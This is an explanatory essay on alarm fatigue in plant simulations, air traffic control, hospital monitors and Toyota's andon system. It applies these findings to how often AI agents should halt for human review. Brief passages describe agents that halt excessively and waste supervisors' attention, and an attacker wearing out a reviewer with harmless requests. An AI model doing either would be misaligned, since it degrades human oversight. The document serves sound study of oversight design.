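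False alarms also reduced reliance. The third group's alarm never missed a failure, so these students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But even in trials with no failure and no alarm, they tracked worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think one reason may be that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A person discovers a false alarm within seconds but may not discover a miss until much later, so false alarms may lead them to distrust the whole system.

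This finding is less settled than the one about compliance. Dixon and colleagues had only about eight people per group. Wiczorek and Meyer also found that people whose system was prone to false alarms rechecked more often after both alarms and silence, but only when the perceived risk was high. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms made their participants trust the green light less. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of student pilots watching for other aircraft, more false alerts lowered compliance but improved the pilots' performance on the flying task. Supervisors of an agent that halts too often may therefore stop watching it between halts, or they may not, so a developer shouldn't count on the time saved.

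### Air traffic controllers

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and no experience with the alarm. The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers, whose software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 such alerts in the United States. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with a range of 28 to 58 percent.

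Centers with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response. But there was no evidence that controllers there neglected true alerts or answered them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper on five facilities, likewise finds that more false alerts were not associated with slower responses to true ones or with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

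This shows that a warning system can be wrong nearly half the time without experienced people ignoring its true warnings. It also shows that a response rate alone can mislead, since a controller who leaves false alerts alone has a lower rate than one who reacts to everything. An earlier government report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. That finding doesn't show whether anyone overlooked a real danger.

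There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to AI agents. Controllers watch the same aircraft as the alerting software, so they can check an alert at a glance and often know about the conflict already, whereas a developer who has left an agent alone for an hour has to find out what it was doing. The controllers' alerts also had a precision of 42 to 72 percent, compared with 7 percent in the worked example.

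Other air traffic alerts are less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in the airspace between airports. They based the estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so a real danger that a controller overlooked could have counted as a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false. The American centers had a far lower rate of false alerts, so we can infer little from their controllers' good record about how people respond to alerts that are almost always false.

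### When ignoring halts makes sense

Manzey and colleagues consider ignoring unreliable alarms rational in their first experiment, though not from the standpoint of safety. A student who had no way to check the alarms, and whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time, did best by ignoring them all, because missing a fault and responding to a false alarm each lost two points. In a real plant, missing a fault may be a hundred times worse than making an unnecessary inspection.

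A supervisor who can't tell one halt from another faces much the same calculation as the halter does in setting its own threshold. Answering is worthwhile if the precision times the loss from a miss is greater than the share of false halts times the loss from answering one. In the example, the loss is 100 for a miss and 9, in supervisor time, for a false halt, so the break-even precision is 9/109, or about 8 percent.

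The 47 halts had a precision of 25 percent, so the supervisor should answer all of them. The 273 halts had a precision of just under 7 percent, so ignoring them all would be slightly better than answering them all. A supervisor who ignored them would be discounting sensibly, and the problem would be the halter's low threshold. But if answering a false halt took only 1 unit, the break-even precision would be about 1 percent, and ignoring the 273 halts would be a serious failure.

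A calculation that favors ignoring halts may leave out losses that fall on others. A supervisor who loses 9 units by answering a halt but nothing when a problem slips through will ignore halts that are well worth answering. The halter's incentives are skewed in the same way when it loses nothing by using the supervisor's time. Where misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Airlines usually have such a rule for the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft.

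Supervisors can also keep ignoring halts after the reasons for doing so are gone. Suppose a developer improves an agent so that a third of its halts are warranted instead of 7 percent. A supervisor who dismisses halts unread won't notice the improvement. The participants in the chemical plant experiments were better informed, because they had a training block with a buzzer for each wrong decision, and afterward the researchers told them exactly how often the alarm was right.

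A supervisor who can see which halts rest on stronger evidence can choose which to answer, instead of answering or ignoring them all. Manzey and colleagues mention alarms that indicate how likely a danger is, which in earlier research improved decisions considerably when people had no other information.

### A reviewer who tires

An overloaded supervisor may miss real problems without having lost faith in the halts. Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and gets steadily worse after that:

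reliability at review n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 0.8 probability of catching a dangerous action at the 35th review and a 0.2 probability from the 65th onward. Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A program called the guard chooses which actions to escalate to the reviewer. The guard lets dangerous actions through itself if it escalates too few, while escalating too many leads the tired reviewer to approve them.

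At a capacity of 25, escalating everything let 57 percent of dangerous actions through, compared with 42 percent at the best escalation rate. Doubling the capacity lowered these figures to 39 and 22 percent, but escalating everything was still worse. Turan adds that an attacker could exploit the decline by wearing the reviewer out with harmless requests.

Turan assumed this curve and did not measure it. The modeled reviewer starts out perfect, which no real one is, and does not recover after a break. Fatigue depends only on the number of reviews, so warranted requests tire the reviewer as much as pointless ones. The best escalation rate also depends on the test set. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or a block, whereas most steps an ordinary agent takes are presumably harmless.

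The same curve can still show what fatigue might do to the 1,000-step example. Suppose one supervisor has a capacity of 50 reviews and the warranted halts are spread evenly among the false ones. The supervisor handles all 47 halts from the more reluctant halter properly and catches 11.6 problems. The more eager halter makes 273 halts, of which 18.3 are warranted. The supervisor is fully reliable for the first 50, gets steadily worse over the next 40 and is 20 percent reliable for the remaining 183. Reliability averages about 40 percent, so the supervisor catches only about 7.4 problems.

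| Halts | Supervisors | Average reliability | Problems caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1 | 100% | 11.6 |
| 273 | 1 | 40% | 7.4 |
| 273 | 2 | 61% | 11.1 |
| 273 | 3 | 81% | 14.8 |
| 273 | 6 | 100% | 18.3 |

Two supervisors who share the 273 halts catch slightly fewer problems than one supervisor with 47 halts. Six supervisors get 45 or 46 halts each, stay within their capacity and catch all 18.3 problems. But the 255 false halts still take up just as much time in total, and only about three of each supervisor's halts are warranted. The curve does not include any loss of trust that so many false halts might cause.

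The harm from the extra halts depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If reliability fell by 0.004 per review rather than 0.02, one supervisor would catch as many problems among 273 halts as among 47. The same would be true if the decline were as steep as Turan assumes but started after about 130 reviews instead of 50. Either seems possible for a person who does quick reviews with regular breaks, but unlikely for someone who has to read unfamiliar code each time.

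A supervisor also finds more problems by starting with the halts backed by the strongest evidence, but only if the agent reports the strength of its evidence accurately and the halts can wait while the supervisor sorts them. The first 50 halts then contain nearly 12 of the 18.3 warranted ones, and the supervisor reviews those while still fresh. Including the few caught later, one supervisor finds about 14 problems among the 273 halts, almost twice as many as in random order and more than the 11.6 found among the 47.

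## What hospital alarms show about ignored signals

On some hospital wards, only about one monitor alarm in a hundred requires action. Nurses on these wards answer most alarms slowly, but they seem to reach the important ones fast. The results from the simulated chemical plant might have led us to expect nurses to ignore nearly every alarm, since students who could not check their alarms ignored most of them even at a precision of 10 percent.

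### Where the alarms come from

A bedside monitor reads a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen through sensors on the body, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. These limits often come from preset profiles. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a children's hospital where doctors who ordered monitoring chose one of four profiles, for younger infants, older infants, children or adults. Nurses needed a doctor's order to change the limits. A single profile for all children over a year old is bound to be too tight for some of them.

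ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) cites an estimate that 85 to 99 percent of alarms need no intervention. It attributes these alarms to default settings that nobody adjusted for the patient, limits that are too tight, and dried-out electrodes, the sticky pads that pick up the heart's signal.

Loose or faulty sensors can cause more alarms than anything else. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in two months. About 340,000 were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor can't get a reading.

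Many other alarms respond to a real change that ends before anyone arrives. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a newborn unit where 94 percent of oxygen alarms were low-priority, and two thirds of those ended without anyone silencing them. Staff may have helped some of these babies, for instance by raising their oxygen, but the alarm log alone could not show this.

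The people who could prevent these alarms bear little of the burden of answering them. A manufacturer that chooses a tight default limit doesn't have to respond when the alarm sounds, and it probably fears one missed emergency more than a thousand needless alarms. "It's pretty easy to have them monitored," a doctor told Johansson and colleagues, adding that taking a patient off the monitor is a more active decision. Several of the doctor's colleagues thought that inexperienced teams connected more patients without asking what the monitor was for. The nurse who has to answer the alarms chose neither the limits nor, in many cases, the monitoring, which is the same externality that arises when halting is easy.

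*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. Most made no sound, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

### Wrong, unneeded and actionable alarms

People use "false alarm" for two different things. The monitor may be wrong about the patient, as when a child kicks and the machine misreads the movement. Or it may be right about a change that needs no response. Bonafide and colleagues avoid the term for this reason. They call an alarm valid if it correctly identifies the patient's physical state. A valid alarm is actionable if it leads to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done so. They sorted 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions, leaving out technical ones:

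| Alarm | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid: the monitor misread the patient | 24% | 61% |
| Valid, but needing no action | 63% | 38% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |

Better sensors would remove many of the ward's needless alarms but a much smaller share of those in intensive care. In intensive care, 95 percent of heart-rate alarms were valid, meaning that the child's heart rate was outside the set limits, but only 1 percent were actionable, because such a heart rate seldom meant that the child needed a nurse. An AI agent makes the same kind of mistake when it halts over a real but harmless oddity in the code, and reading the code more accurately would not prevent it.

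The ward's 1 percent is near the bottom of the range across studies. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from less than 1 percent to 36 percent, depending on the study. The highest figures came from general wards for adults. Some of the variation is due to how researchers judged the alarms, and only four of the 24 observational studies met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias.

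### More alarms, slower nurses

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children to find out whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room, and 5,070 alarms sounded over 210 hours of filming. They timed responses only to potentially critical types of alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, measuring from the start of the alarm until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

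For each of these alarms, the researchers counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous 120 minutes. They compared alarms with counts of fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. In both units, nurses responded more slowly as the count rose from one group to the next. The test accounted for differences between nurses, so the result isn't simply due to slower nurses having patients with more alarms.

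Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the child's illness. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also give the nurse a lot of other work. Or the nurse may have looked in ten minutes earlier, found the child pulling at a sensor, and reasonably guessed that the next alarm had the same cause. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue "could explain" the findings.

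Two older studies in the review by Paine and colleagues suggest different reasons why nurses respond slowly to alarms. On a ward for adults recovering from surgery, nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference, which suggests that the nurses were overloaded rather than that they disbelieved the alarms. In a cardiac unit, nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their alarms was valid. This looks more like disbelief, but those nurses also had sicker patients.

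### A larger study with a different answer

Bonafide and his team published a larger study in 2017. According to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, they filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235.

With more data, the researchers could separate the influences on response time. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer had any effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists what did, as adjusted median response times:

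| Influence | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Earlier alarm from this patient needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 min | No: 10.7 min |
| Patient on the complex care service | Yes: 5.3 min | No: 11.1 min |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |
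| Nurse's experience | Under one year: 4.4 min | One year or more: 8.8 min |

Each hour of the shift also added about 15 percent to the nurses' response time, so it doubled in about five hours. Turan's simulated reviewer similarly gets worse as reviews pile up, although the nurses became slower and not necessarily more likely to miss something. The slowdown may come from tiredness, the day's accumulated alarms, or extra work late in a shift.

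The nurses responded faster when the alarm signaled a potentially deadly condition, when the child was fragile, when nobody else was there to call for help, or when an earlier alarm from that child had been real. These factors make up most of the table, and they have little to do with distrust of alarms in general. Responding faster after a real alarm is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, because a child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again. Bonafide and colleagues suspected this effect in 2015 but had too few such cases to test it.

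The effect of staffing suggests that nurses are overloaded. The recordings contain about 21 alarms per patient per hour, so a nurse with three such patients would get about one a minute. If each trip took two minutes, answering every alarm would require more than two hours of work per hour.

The longer response times of experienced nurses are harder to interpret, because these nurses may have become numb to alarms or may have learned which ones can wait. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 intensive-care nurses in China that support both explanations. Some new nurses stopped what they were doing for any alarm, while others didn't notice one sounding beside them. With experience, nurses learned to judge urgency from an alarm's tone and color. But one nurse with a year's experience said that after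 a long time "you kind of become immune to the alarm sounds".

Nurses answered the 50 actionable alarms in about a minute on average, and no delay put any of the 100 patients in danger, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Bonafide told the news service that the nurses' "intuition was correct."

That may be a little too generous. Finding no harm in a hundred patients is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about three in a hundred, which would be far too high for a children's ward. If the 2017 study defined "actionable" as the earlier one did, the definition may also make the nurses' responses look better than they were. Suppose a child's oxygen dips and a nurse arrives within a minute and repositions the child. That alarm counts as actionable because the nurse did something. If the nurse comes ten minutes later and the child has recovered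 alone, reviewers may well decide that the same alarm needed no action. So besides actionable alarms prompting fast responses, fast responses can help make alarms count as actionable.

### Sorting alarms by importance

The two studies by Bonafide and his team conflict less than they seem to. In the 2015 study, the researchers classed alarms as potentially critical by type alone, and on the ward 99 percent of all alarms about the patient's condition needed no action. The slowdown they measured there was therefore almost entirely in answering harmless alarms, so it is weak evidence of how people responded to the few that mattered.

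The researchers quoted by Healio theorize that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening, and decide from that whether to go at once. Similarly, most of the 20 nurses and managers interviewed in Beijing for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) said that how fast they responded depended on the alarm's possible consequences.

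Monitors in the Swedish emergency departments label alarms by severity, which allows a test on a much larger scale. Level 1 alarms signal severe problems such as a stopped heart, and level 2 alarms signal milder ones such as a moderately fast pulse. Johansson and colleagues found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm level 1 alarms and 132 seconds to confirm level 2 alarms.

Both times rose when there were more alarms, but the time for milder alarms rose much more. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for severe alarms, while an extra 4.8 added one second for milder ones. Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour in the early morning to about 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship is linear, those 250 extra alarms an hour would add about two seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for milder ones. The estimate of 128 is imprecise (the confidence interval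 runs from 67 to 1,000), but even the lower end implies an added delay of under four seconds.

Staff have to confirm a severe alarm at the bedside, so somebody goes there, but the log doesn't record what they then do for the patient. A milder alarm goes silent by itself if the reading returns to normal, so staff have little reason to hurry to confirm it. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true. Still, the pattern fits that of the American air traffic controllers, who left many false alerts unanswered without neglecting the true ones.

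Sorting alarms by how urgent they look fails when a real emergency looks routine. Suppose a nurse hears 1,000 alarms, ten of them for real emergencies. Fifty alarms look urgent, including eight of the ten real ones. The nurse answers the urgent-looking alarms in one minute and the rest in ten. The median response time to a real emergency is one minute, even though two patients wait ten. The nurse also has almost no chance to learn to spot the emergencies that look routine, because only one in 475 routine-looking alarms is real.

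A manager in the Beijing study described this lack of feedback. Alarm-related harm seemed rare, she said, "and sometimes I don't pay that much attention to alarms". Overload makes the problem worse. One nurse interviewed by Zhu and colleagues had seen others switch off blood-pressure monitoring to stop the noise, after which the machine would stay silent even if the patient's pressure collapsed. A nurse who does that is no longer sorting dangerous alarms from harmless ones, because both disappear.

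### Alarms that belong to everyone

An alarm can also go unanswered because each person who hears it expects someone else to respond. In the Swedish departments, alarms sounded at the bedside and at a central screen beside the team's workstation, but nobody had the job of watching that screen. Neighboring teams could hear the beeping too.

When Johansson and colleagues asked who was responsible, almost all of the 20 staff members they interviewed said the whole team was, though probably the nurse in the end. A few thought it was the most senior doctor. A physician with ten years' experience said that when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse may not react, and the doctor may not either, "because they think it's someone else problem."

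An alarm could go unanswered even if everyone in the room believes it and has time to respond. Adding more people who hear it may make this worse. A halt that an AI agent sends to a channel shared by ten developers could also go unanswered, even if it is rare and well-founded.

### The record of harm

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 hospital reports of serious events related to alarms from January 2009 to June 2012 (ECRI, 2013). The patient died in 80 cases, permanently lost some function in 13, and needed extra care or a longer stay in five. A separate Food and Drug Administration database showed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years, according to *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013).

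Both figures are hard to interpret. Reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, so the true number is probably much higher, as HealthLeaders notes. But "alarm-related" covers more than ignored alarms. KFF Health News' *Sounding An Alarm On Alarms* lists falls, treatment delays, ventilator problems and medication errors among the events the commission traced to alarm systems. The commission did name alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor.

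The deaths should be compared with the number of real emergencies that set off an alarm, which nobody has counted nationally. They look very rare next to the total number of alarms, since one hospital's intensive care units alone produced 2.5 million in a month, but nearly all of those were harmless and ignoring them could not have killed anyone. The reports show that patients die when alarms fail to bring help, which a study of 100 patients could easily miss. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, still require hospitals to work on improving the safety of alarm systems.

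### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If needless alarms cause neglect, removing them should help nurses respond faster and make patients safer. Hospitals have removed many of them. Paine and colleagues describe a children's ward that went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40. The ward widened the alarm limits, added short delays before alarms sounded, changed electrodes daily and took children off monitors sooner. A cardiac unit cut audible alarms by 89 percent.

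Much less is known about the effects on patients. Only five of the eight alarm-reduction studies in the review measured safety, and the review gives no response times for any of them. The children's ward reported no missed emergencies. Another hospital had fewer emergency rescues and fewer transfers to intensive care, but it had also started monitoring every patient's oxygen, which may explain the improvement.

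In a randomized trial in a recovery room, alarms sounded when a patient's blood oxygen fell below either 90 percent, the usual limit, or 85 percent. The lower limit cut alarms by 61 percent, but true episodes of low oxygen lasting more than a minute were more common, at 6 percent compared with 2 percent. Presumably some of the alarms between 85 and 90 percent had been prompting nurses to act before the problem got worse. In signal detection terms, lowering the limit raised the threshold for an alarm, which led to fewer alarms but more misses. A 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms, but it would also have postponed the warning of a sudden, severe drop.

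Better equipment avoids this trade-off because it makes real problems easier to distinguish from false ones. In another randomized trial, disposable electrode wires produced 29 percent fewer alarms for lost signals than reusable ones, with no reported harm. Alarms from misread signals were about as common with both types.

Later research has only partly filled the gap. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, includes a study in which nonactionable alarms fell by 43 percent after heart-rate and breathing limits were adjusted by 15 percent, reportedly without compromising safety. But Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* and judged the effects of alarm management on safety uncertain. They found little direct evidence on whether nurses watch over patients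 better afterward.

*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) tested a tool that reminded nurses to manage their alarms. Nurses with the tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group did. They also had fewer repeated alarms and better response times than before, but this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a comparison with the control group.

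The most direct test of patient outcomes concerns a different device, a pressure pad that sounds an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets out of bed. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 Australian wards to either reduce or eliminate their use of these alarms. The wards started with about ten falls per 1,000 patient-days. Hospital representatives decided in advance that an increase of up to two would be acceptable, given that the alarms cost money, take staff time and disrupt sleep.

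Wards that reduced their alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, with an upper confidence limit just under two, so the trial narrowly ruled out an unacceptable increase. Wards that eliminated their alarms had an estimated 0.90 more, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase for them. Many wards strayed from their assigned level of use, which makes any difference harder to detect. Patients on the wards that eliminated the alarms reported less disturbed sleep.

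Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of these alarms were false and a nurse outside the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. An unsteady patient can fall well before then, so the alarm may do little good even if the nurse believes it and comes straight away. Reducing false alarms would not solve that problem.

None of these studies tests both whether fewer alarms lead to faster responses and whether those faster responses reduce harm to patients. If nurses already reach most actionable alarms within a minute, cutting the number of alarms may not make those responses much faster. The main benefits would then be more time for other work and a better response to the rare emergency that looks routine.

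### A fixed rule and a judgment

A monitor follows a fixed rule and sounds whenever a reading crosses the limit, even if the nurse checked the same child a minute ago and found nothing wrong. A factory worker or an AI agent judges whether to stop, and can consider what happened last time, look for more evidence first, and explain the reason. In the 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues, the text message to the nurse's phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor"; a well-designed halt would include more information. Permission prompts also follow a fixed rule, so they resemble monitor alarms more closely than halts do.

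An agent can judge whether a problem is worth stopping for, so its halts should be capable of much higher precision than monitor alarms. But its misjudgments can also mislead the developer, a risk that nurses face less often. Nurses sort alarms partly by what they know independently of the monitor, such as how ill the child is and whether a parent is in the room. A developer who has been away for an hour may have only the agent's account. If the agent mistakes a serious problem for a minor one, its message will probably describe it as minor, and a developer who sorts halts by description will leave that one until last.

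## How andon keeps frequent pulls from being ignored

A team leader on a Toyota assembly line may get a call for help every five minutes. In the Swedish emergency departments, each nurse had an alarm every three or four minutes, and staff were slow to confirm the milder ones. By most accounts, Toyota's team leaders reach the worker within seconds. Yet according to Lean Blog (2014), Toyota encourages workers to pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem, which should produce many false halts.

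### One pull

Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, describes the procedure as it was in 1992. CIMM, a Brazilian industry website, hosts a student's detailed digest of the case. A new car reached each station every 57 seconds. Green and red lines on the floor marked where the worker's job on that car began and ended, and a yellow line between them marked the point by which 70 percent of the work should be finished.

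A worker who had fallen behind at the yellow line or noticed any other problem pulled an overhead cord. A light flashed, loud music played and the station's number appeared on a signboard, while the car kept moving. The team leader ran over and, if the problem was fixable, pulled the cord again to turn off the music and lights. Otherwise the leader left the signal on, and that segment of the line stopped when the car reached the red line. When it stopped, the group leader, who supervised several team leaders, came immediately.

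This rule is called the fixed-position stop. The time between pull and stop is 5 to 30 seconds, according to the manufacturing experts Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, whom Lean Blog cites. At Georgetown, a pull at the yellow line left about 17 seconds before the line stopped. Christoph Roser, who writes AllAboutLean, estimates that a team leader takes about 15 seconds to reach the worker. The leader may therefore often have had time only to judge whether the problem was fixable.

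The delay also protects everyone else's work. At the fixed position, workers along the line have all just finished a job. A sudden stop would interrupt them halfway through, and according to Toyota's handbook, this could cause new defects.

The painted lines make it easier to know when to pull. A worker can see at a glance that a car has passed the yellow line with half the work still to do. In signal detection terms, a clear standard for normal work raises d′, so workers can halt often without halting at random. According to the case, Toyota's tools for exposing problems worked only if the plant had first standardized and documented the normal process.

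### Pulling without stopping

Tierney reports in *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess* (about 2004) that Georgetown workers pulled their cords 2,500 times a shift, while the line stopped for a total of six to eight minutes. The stopped time averaged less than a fifth of a second per pull. If every pull had stopped the line for ten seconds, the stops would have taken almost seven hours.

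In 1992, each worker pulled the andon cord about a dozen times a shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. The others took some of the team leader's time but did not delay the cars. A manager who worries about output therefore has little reason to discourage pulling.

Stopping the line can make sense even when output is the only concern. In *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines*, General Motors researchers Li and Blumenfeld (2005) modeled andon lines mathematically and showed that stopping to fix defects produces more good items when repairs are short.

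Stopping the line to fix defects increases the output of good cars only if repairs are short. Suppose a line builds one car a minute and one car in 20 has a defect. If nobody stops the line, it produces 57 good cars an hour. If it stops for 30 seconds to fix each defect, it produces about 58.5 cars, all of them good. If each repair takes two minutes, it produces only 54.5. The break-even repair time is just over a minute, about the interval between cars. The example leaves out the expense of repairing finished cars, which would favor stopping. Neither the example nor Li and Blumenfeld's result shows whether team leaders keep answering pulls.

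When the line does stop, the stop affects only part of the plant, because small stocks of cars between segments let the next segment keep working for a while. *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, an MIT teaching case by Flinchbaugh, describes a factory with six segments of about 33 stations each and room for 15 cars between segments. Drawing on Mishina's data, Flinchbaugh assumes that a worker completes 550 jobs on average for every pull that stops the line.

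With one worker per station, somebody would then stop a given segment about once every 17 cars, or every 29 minutes at his pace of 103 seconds per car. Without the stocks, the 200 or so stations would form one line, and somebody would stop the whole line about every five minutes. Workers would presumably think harder about pulling if each stop held up 200 people instead of 33.

Flinchbaugh notes that these stocks tie up inventory and make problems harder to solve. Toyota limits them to about ten minutes of production in total, according to Liker and Meier.

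### How many pulls

Published counts of andon pulls at Toyota's Georgetown plant conflict. The well-known figure of 2,000 a week comes from a BBC story, *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). But Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, says Toyota's virtual tour of the plant gave a figure of 5,000 a day. Tierney's figure of 2,500 a shift gives the same total if the plant ran two shifts.

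| Source | Reported count | Pulls per day | Pulls per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishina's case, 1992 | About 12 per worker per shift | About 8,500 | About 9 |
| Tierney, about 2004 | 2,500 per shift | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Virtual tour, quoted by Miller | 5,000 per day | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Schifferes, 2007 | 2,000 per week | 400 | 0.2 |

The daily figure for 1992 assumes one worker at each of the plant's 353 assembly stations on each of two shifts, and output of about 900 cars a day. The other rows use Miller's 2,000 cars a day. Schifferes's figure is so much lower that it may cover only part of the plant, or he may have written "week" where his source said "shift". Either number is far higher than at Ford, where workers pulled the cord twice a week.

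If the counts are comparable, pulls per car fell by almost three quarters between 1992 and 2004, perhaps because Toyota removed many of the causes. But in 1992 the plant had recently switched to a new Camry and was adding a station wagon, so it probably had more problems than usual.

### One leader for eight workers

A plant that Lean Blog visited in Toyota City, Japan, had an average of one team leader for every eight workers. If each of those eight pulled the cord 12 times in a shift with 7.5 hours of working time, as at Georgetown, the leader would get about 13 calls an hour. At 30 seconds each, the calls would take up 11 percent of the leader's time.

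Georgetown's teams usually had only four workers and a leader, so each leader had half as many calls. Roser writes that in many Western plants the first person to respond looks after 20 to 30 workers and also has paperwork and other duties.

| Workers per leader | Calls per hour | Leader's time at 30 seconds per call | Leader's time at 60 seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5% | 11% |
| 8 | 13 | 11% | 21% |
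| 25 | 40 | 33% | 67% |

If pulls come at random times, the chance that a new call comes while the leader is busy equals the share of time the leader spends on calls. This happens to about one call in nine with eight workers and 30-second calls, but to two in three with 25 workers and 60-second calls. Few of those workers will get help before their car reaches the fixed position, so the line will stop much more often even though each worker pulls no more often than before.

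The Swedish nurses had 17 or 18 alarms an hour, not many more than the 13 calls in this example, so the number of signals alone can't explain why people neglect them. A nurse has patients to care for between alarms, and a visit to the bedside may take several minutes, whereas a team leader's main job is to help the workers nearby.

Toyota managers have to keep team leaders free to answer calls. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* summarizes a book by Takehiko Harada, who warns against giving team leaders routine production work just because no light is flashing. A leader who is busy building cars will answer late, and the worker will fall further behind. When there are no calls, Harada wants the leader to look into the causes of earlier ones.

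In practice the rule has exceptions. Team leaders at Georgetown filled in when a worker had to leave the line. Roser says team leaders also cover absences, and the next team's leader then helps both teams. If both teams have eight workers, that leader's calls double to about 26 an hour, which take up 21 percent of the leader's time at 30 seconds each. The leader can manage this for a while, but it leaves less spare time for responding quickly.

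This attention is expensive. In a team of four workers and a leader, one person in five is there largely to help the others, and Georgetown paid its leaders 5 to 8 percent more than the workers. Pulling the cord is easy for a worker partly because Toyota already pays someone to respond.

### Going every time

Toyota's rules require team leaders to look before dismissing a call. According to Harada, someone asked Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most closely associated with Toyota's production system, what standard procedure people who support the line should follow. Ohno said they should start moving as soon as the andon flashed.

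Manzey and colleagues recommended the same kind of rule for dangerous plants. The rule works only if each call takes little time to answer, since a leader who needed ten minutes per call couldn't answer 13 calls an hour.

A team leader at Toyota can check a pull in seconds, even though the signal contains very little information. The signboard shows only a station number, much like the text messages to nurses at the children's hospital. But the leader is usually within 50 feet of the worker, knows the job and can see the car, and the worker can point to the problem. A similarly quick check nearly removed the cry-wolf effect in the simulated chemical plant when people weren't too busy.

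Unlike the shared alarms in the Swedish departments, each call is also the responsibility of one person, the worker's own team leader. Everybody nearby can see whether the leader has come.

We don't know how many pulls are false, because the published counts don't separate false pulls from warranted ones. A pull can be warranted without leading to a stop, so one stop in 12 pulls doesn't mean that precision is only 8 percent. For example, a worker who is five seconds behind needs the leader, and a leader who helps the worker catch up has prevented a stop. Some pulls clearly are false, though, since Lean Blog's account of the visit to Toyota City mentions leaders who establish that a suspected problem isn't one. Andon may work well partly because precision is high, in which case we can learn less from it about how people cope with mostly false signals.

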